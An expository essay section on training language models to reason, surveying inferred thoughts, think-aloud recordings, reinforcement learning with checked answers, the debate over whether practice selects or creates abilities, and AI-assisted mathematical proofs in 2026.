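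Methods that reward the model's own predictions avoid hindsight, because the model writes each thought before it sees what comes next. In *Quiet-STaR*, *RLP* and the reward stage of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a thought that tried one idea and rejected it could earn a reward if it led to a better prediction. Tan and colleagues saw the thoughts grow longer as the rewards rose, though length alone doesn't show that the model was trying and rejecting ideas. These methods may therefore teach a model to search in a way that works for the model but need not resemble the writer's search.

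### When invented thoughts could do harm

For hidden computation, a useful thought may be good enough even if it isn't the writer's, because a model that finds its own correct route from a problem to its answer has still learned something. But if the writer relied on information that isn't in the text, the model guessing the thoughts has to make it up. Asked for the thoughts behind "start antibiotics", it might write that the patient has a high fever. If that thought comes before the passage in training, the model being trained learns to invent a symptom and then act on it. This resembles the leakage that occurs when a teacher has seen an answer its student can't see.

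The published tests would probably not detect this, since they mostly cover mathematics, science and programming, where the question usually contains the information the model needs. A suitable test would use medical notes or product reviews and count how often the model's output includes facts it was not given. Comparing models trained on notes with and without inferred thoughts would show whether the thoughts made this more common.

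### Recordings of people thinking aloud

Researchers can record people thinking aloud instead of guessing at their thoughts. The recordings include the hesitations and dead ends that a finished answer leaves out, although people can report only what they are paying attention to. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings and turned each into a graph of the player's search. These graphs agreed moderately with human coding.

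*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people working on a set of 30 problems that needed no specialist knowledge. The median transcript was 326 words, so the collection probably totals around half a million words. GPT-4o-mini generated about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts for the main TinyLlama experiment, well over a thousand times as much.

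Both teams made their recordings to study reasoning, not to train models on them. Even a system designed to talk while it works may learn from generated reasoning, as in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1 produced all the reasoning data. Generated reasoning is used partly because human reasoning is expensive to collect. Zelikman and colleagues point this out in *Quiet-STaR*, adding that human reasoning offers no clear way to reach problems harder than the people recorded can solve. The existing recordings are also of short puzzles, so a model can learn little from them about how an expert spends months on a research problem.

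Small collections could still help test the guessers. Researchers could show a guesser only a player's final solution to a Game of 24 puzzle, ask for the thoughts behind it, and compare the result with the recorded search. They could count how many of the player's abandoned combinations the guesser included and how many others it made up. The windmill thread would allow a harder version of this test if it wasn't in the guesser's training data.

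If the guessers did badly, the recordings might also help improve them. *STaR* needed only ten worked examples to get started, so a few thousand transcripts might be enough to teach a guesser what a real search looks like. The guesser could then write thoughts for much more text, and researchers could compare a model trained on those thoughts with one trained on GPT-4o-mini's tidier explanations.

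## Learning by trial and correction

A Countdown player who has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 can find (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 by trying combinations and checking them with simple arithmetic, without knowing how anyone else found it. A language model can learn in much the same way. It writes its own steps, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to record or guess an expert's reasoning, because the model only needs steps that reach the right answer, and these may differ from the expert's.

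Practice also avoids some of the problems of learning from recordings. The model trains in situations that its own steps produced, so there is less distribution shift, and it learns from the results of its guesses that they were guesses. DAgger and counterfactual teaching have the same advantages but need an expert to comment on each step, whereas practice needs only a program that recognises a right answer.

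### How the training works

Imitation and practice aim at different things:

```
imitation:   maximise the average of log p(expert's text | problem)
practice:    maximise the average of r(problem, attempt) over the model's own attempts
```

The reward r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, the checker compares the answer with a known one, and for programming, it runs tests on the code. GRPO, the most common method, works as follows.

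1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The checker gives each attempt its reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely.
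5. The model writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A correct attempt may contain useless steps, and training reinforces those too. Over many attempts, however, useful steps appear more often in the correct ones than in the incorrect ones.

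A second invented example shows how this can change a model's behaviour. A model tries and checks combinations in 20 per cent of its attempts, and 60 per cent of those succeed. In the rest, it writes an answer straight away and is right 10 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume that in each new round the model uses the two approaches in the same proportions as among the previous round's right answers.

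| Rounds of training | Attempts that try and check | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 59% |

The success rate almost triples, although the model hasn't become better at either approach. A model that never tried and checked would have stayed at 10 per cent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and published a revised account in *Nature* that September. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek applied GRPO to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. The rewards depended on whether the answer was right and whether the output followed a set format, not on the content of the reasoning.

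*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the January results. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the model tried each problem many times and its most common answer was scored. Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark in the *Nature* version.

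During training, the model wrote longer reasoning, went back over its steps, and sometimes stopped to rethink a problem, although DeepSeek had not programmed it to do any of this. DeepSeek called this rethinking an "aha moment". Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marked the changes of direction.

DeepSeek said it left out human reasoning partly for practical reasons. Its earlier work had relied on supervised examples, which take a long time to collect, and it wanted to see what a model could develop without them. R1-Zero's output was often hard to read, so DeepSeek began training its successor, R1, with a small set of examples designed by people. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the benchmark where R1-Zero had scored 77.9.

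R1-Zero still learned from human reasoning, because V3's pretraining text contained plenty of it. Some of R1-Zero's checking may have come from that text. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce the R1-Zero results in which reflection appeared at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had begun to change the model.

### The habits a model needs first

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what a model needs beforehand to benefit from this kind of training. They trained two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identically on Countdown. Both started with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

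The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before training began, and its scores rose as it checked and backtracked more. Llama did little checking or backtracking throughout.

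To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed them, fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, and then repeated the practice. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when every example solution reached a wrong answer, so it had not simply learned the answers. When the examples contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so the improvement did not come just from having room to write.

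With practice, Llama backtracked and checked its work more. The version that started with all four habits set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less, but each of these two habits persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking.

Another experiment links the habits to what writers leave out. Checking and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. Gandhi and colleagues selected pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved with practice about as much as Qwen had. Training on a control set, rewritten the same way from pages with little sign of the habits, led to only limited improvement.

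So a model may need to see only a little writing that leaves the mistakes in, since practice can make a rare habit common. But the evidence comes from one puzzle and two small models, and other tasks may require different habits.

### The case that practice selects

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that practice makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Trained models beat their base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) on a single attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

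An invented pair of problems shows how a model can improve on average while solving fewer problems.

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A model can reach a right answer by luck if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning. The base model solved 25 very hard GSM8K problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The researchers also found that distillation, unlike practice, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning did better than its base at every number of attempts they tested.

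Several 2026 studies support them. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the improvement on any test, after subtracting the reverse cases. The rest of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could already sometimes solve. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of those successes held up. But all the starting models could already reason at length, so the study doesn't show what practice does for a model that can't.

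Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write the text and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4 per cent of positions, and the substitutions recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement on AIME problems. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent.

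The base model could therefore carry out most of the steps, but this doesn't show that it could have made the key decisions. Its accuracy was 10.0 per cent with no help, 14.7 per cent when the researchers used its own first choice at the same kinds of positions, and 18.4 per cent when they used the trained model's choices.

A controlled experiment shows selection more directly. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and trained three versions of a small model to solve problems in it. One worked forwards, one worked backwards, and one used either method at random. All three scored about 80 per cent on short problems, and the researchers then had them practise on longer ones. The version that knew both methods learned when to use each and scored at least 95 per cent, while the other two levelled off at about 60 and 50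 per cent. Practice improved the methods the versions already had, but the researchers saw no version discover a method it hadn't been taught.

### The case that practice creates

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles, with a new language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts.

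Ordinary practice didn't help, because the model's attempts all scored zero and gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Once this training had led the model to solve a whole puzzle very occasionally, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, it still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles in the family.

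Two other papers found similar results. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. However, Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after far more than 16 attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that practice at Countdown helped a model solve puzzles with more numbers and find solutions with a structure it hadn't seen in training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately usually couldn't combine them, and practice hardly helped with problems that needed a new strategy.

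The disagreement partly depends on what counts as new. A model that gets each step of a 30-step solution right half the time will complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate for each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about once in five attempts. The ability to solve the problem is then new for practical purposes, even though the model could sometimes do each step before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on parts a model can solve lets it build solutions its base model didn't produce.

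Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, come closest to reconciling the two sides. They trained small models from scratch on generated arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. On problems in that range, practice improved single attempts but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with up to 20. Practice worked best on problems the models could sometimes solve but had not mastered.

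They also varied how often pretraining included very simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. Later practice didn't carry over to that context at 0 or 0.1 per cent, but at 1 per cent it did, even for problems ten times as long as the pretraining examples. As in the Countdown experiment, practice worked only if the model had first seen some of the right text, but a small amount was enough.

These models have 100 million parameters and work on artificial problems, and nobody has comparable control over a leading model's training data. For the models people use, there is broader evidence that practice selects among abilities the model already has, while the clearest cases of new abilities come from tasks that researchers designed to be unfamiliar. The two sets of results are compatible if practice mostly selects existing abilities on familiar problems and can build new ones when the training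 leads up to them in stages.

### When nothing can check the answer

A program can check a sum, but not whether an essay is persuasive or a research question is worth asking. In such cases, developers often use another model as the judge. Tan and colleagues used one to judge the quality, safety and factual accuracy of ordinary text. At first, their judge rated passages that felt complete above passages that fitted the context. They reduced this bias by training the judge on pairs of texts, one of which another model had deliberately made worse. With judges like this, they improved factual accuracy by 36.2 per cent and safety by 18.5 per cent relative to ordinary pretraining. The model being trained can still learn only what the judge can recognise, and the judge's standards also come from text.

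Even in mathematics, a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced such cases by rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the answer. They could do so because the program that generated the problems also supplied the correct steps, but most human work has no such record.

### When the expert knew something private

Through practice, a model can learn to do reasoning that the text leaves out, but practice can't supply missing information. For example, an engineer might leave the fault code out of a maintenance log. If a model trained to imitate the engineer were rewarded for successful repairs, it would learn to recommend the more common fix every time. More practice couldn't improve on that, because the symptoms don't show which fault the machine has.

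If the model could request the fault code, practice would teach it to ask, because asking leads to more successful repairs. The engineer's log can't teach it that. Practice can therefore teach a model how to look for information, as long as the training environment contains it. A model that practises only on text can't test a laser, as the physicists who built TEA lasers could. For a fact such as a stranger's birthday, practice can at most teach a model to admit that it doesn't know.

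Supplying missing knowledge during practice may not be enough either. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried five ways of giving it the physical set-up it was missing, such as hints or a teacher's derivation. In this small experiment, none of them clearly improved the model's results on new problems more than ordinary practice did.

### The proofs of 2026

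Mathematics is well suited to practice, because a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it and a computer can check the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof and an independent check of it. The proof consists of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, written for the proof checker Lean. Every file passed. Rubinstein also ran a second checker, which other programmers had written separately, and the theorems and everything they depend on passed that too.

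No text could have recorded how to find this proof, because nobody had found one. The literature did supply many of its parts, and Rubinstein has listed the published results it uses. Alpöge contributed the general approach, which combined two quite different ideas, before Claude took over much of the work.

Anthropic gives a fuller account of the search behind an earlier result from August 2026, a new lower bound related to the same hypothesis. An employee who wasn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude began by generating and trying 650 ideas. It wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions to reach the new bound.

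These results show that a model can find important proofs even though mathematicians rarely publish their searches. The 650 ideas look much more like the false starts in the windmill thread than like a finished paper. But the results don't show where Claude learned to search. It could have learned from the few texts that record mistakes, from reasoning that other models generated, from practice with checked answers, or from some combination. To separate these sources, researchers would have to compare versions of the model that each lacked one kind of training, using the same problem and the same number of tokens. Neither account includes such a comparison.

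Human guidance can't be the whole explanation for the August result, because the person involved left the mathematics to the model, but it is harder to rule out in other cases. In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Willison notes that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had already spent almost a year on the problem with extensive help from AI, and that a dispute followed.

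The new proofs also don't show how they were found. The 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis contain every logical step but none of the failed attempts, and are far too long for anyone to read. Rubinstein is using AI models to write a readable guide, which by 22 November had reached 265 pages and still assumed 13 key statements without proof. For the August result, Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the bound. That explanation could be wrong, as Claude's description of how it adds numbers was. The 31 million tokens are a better record because they include Claude's attempts as it made them.
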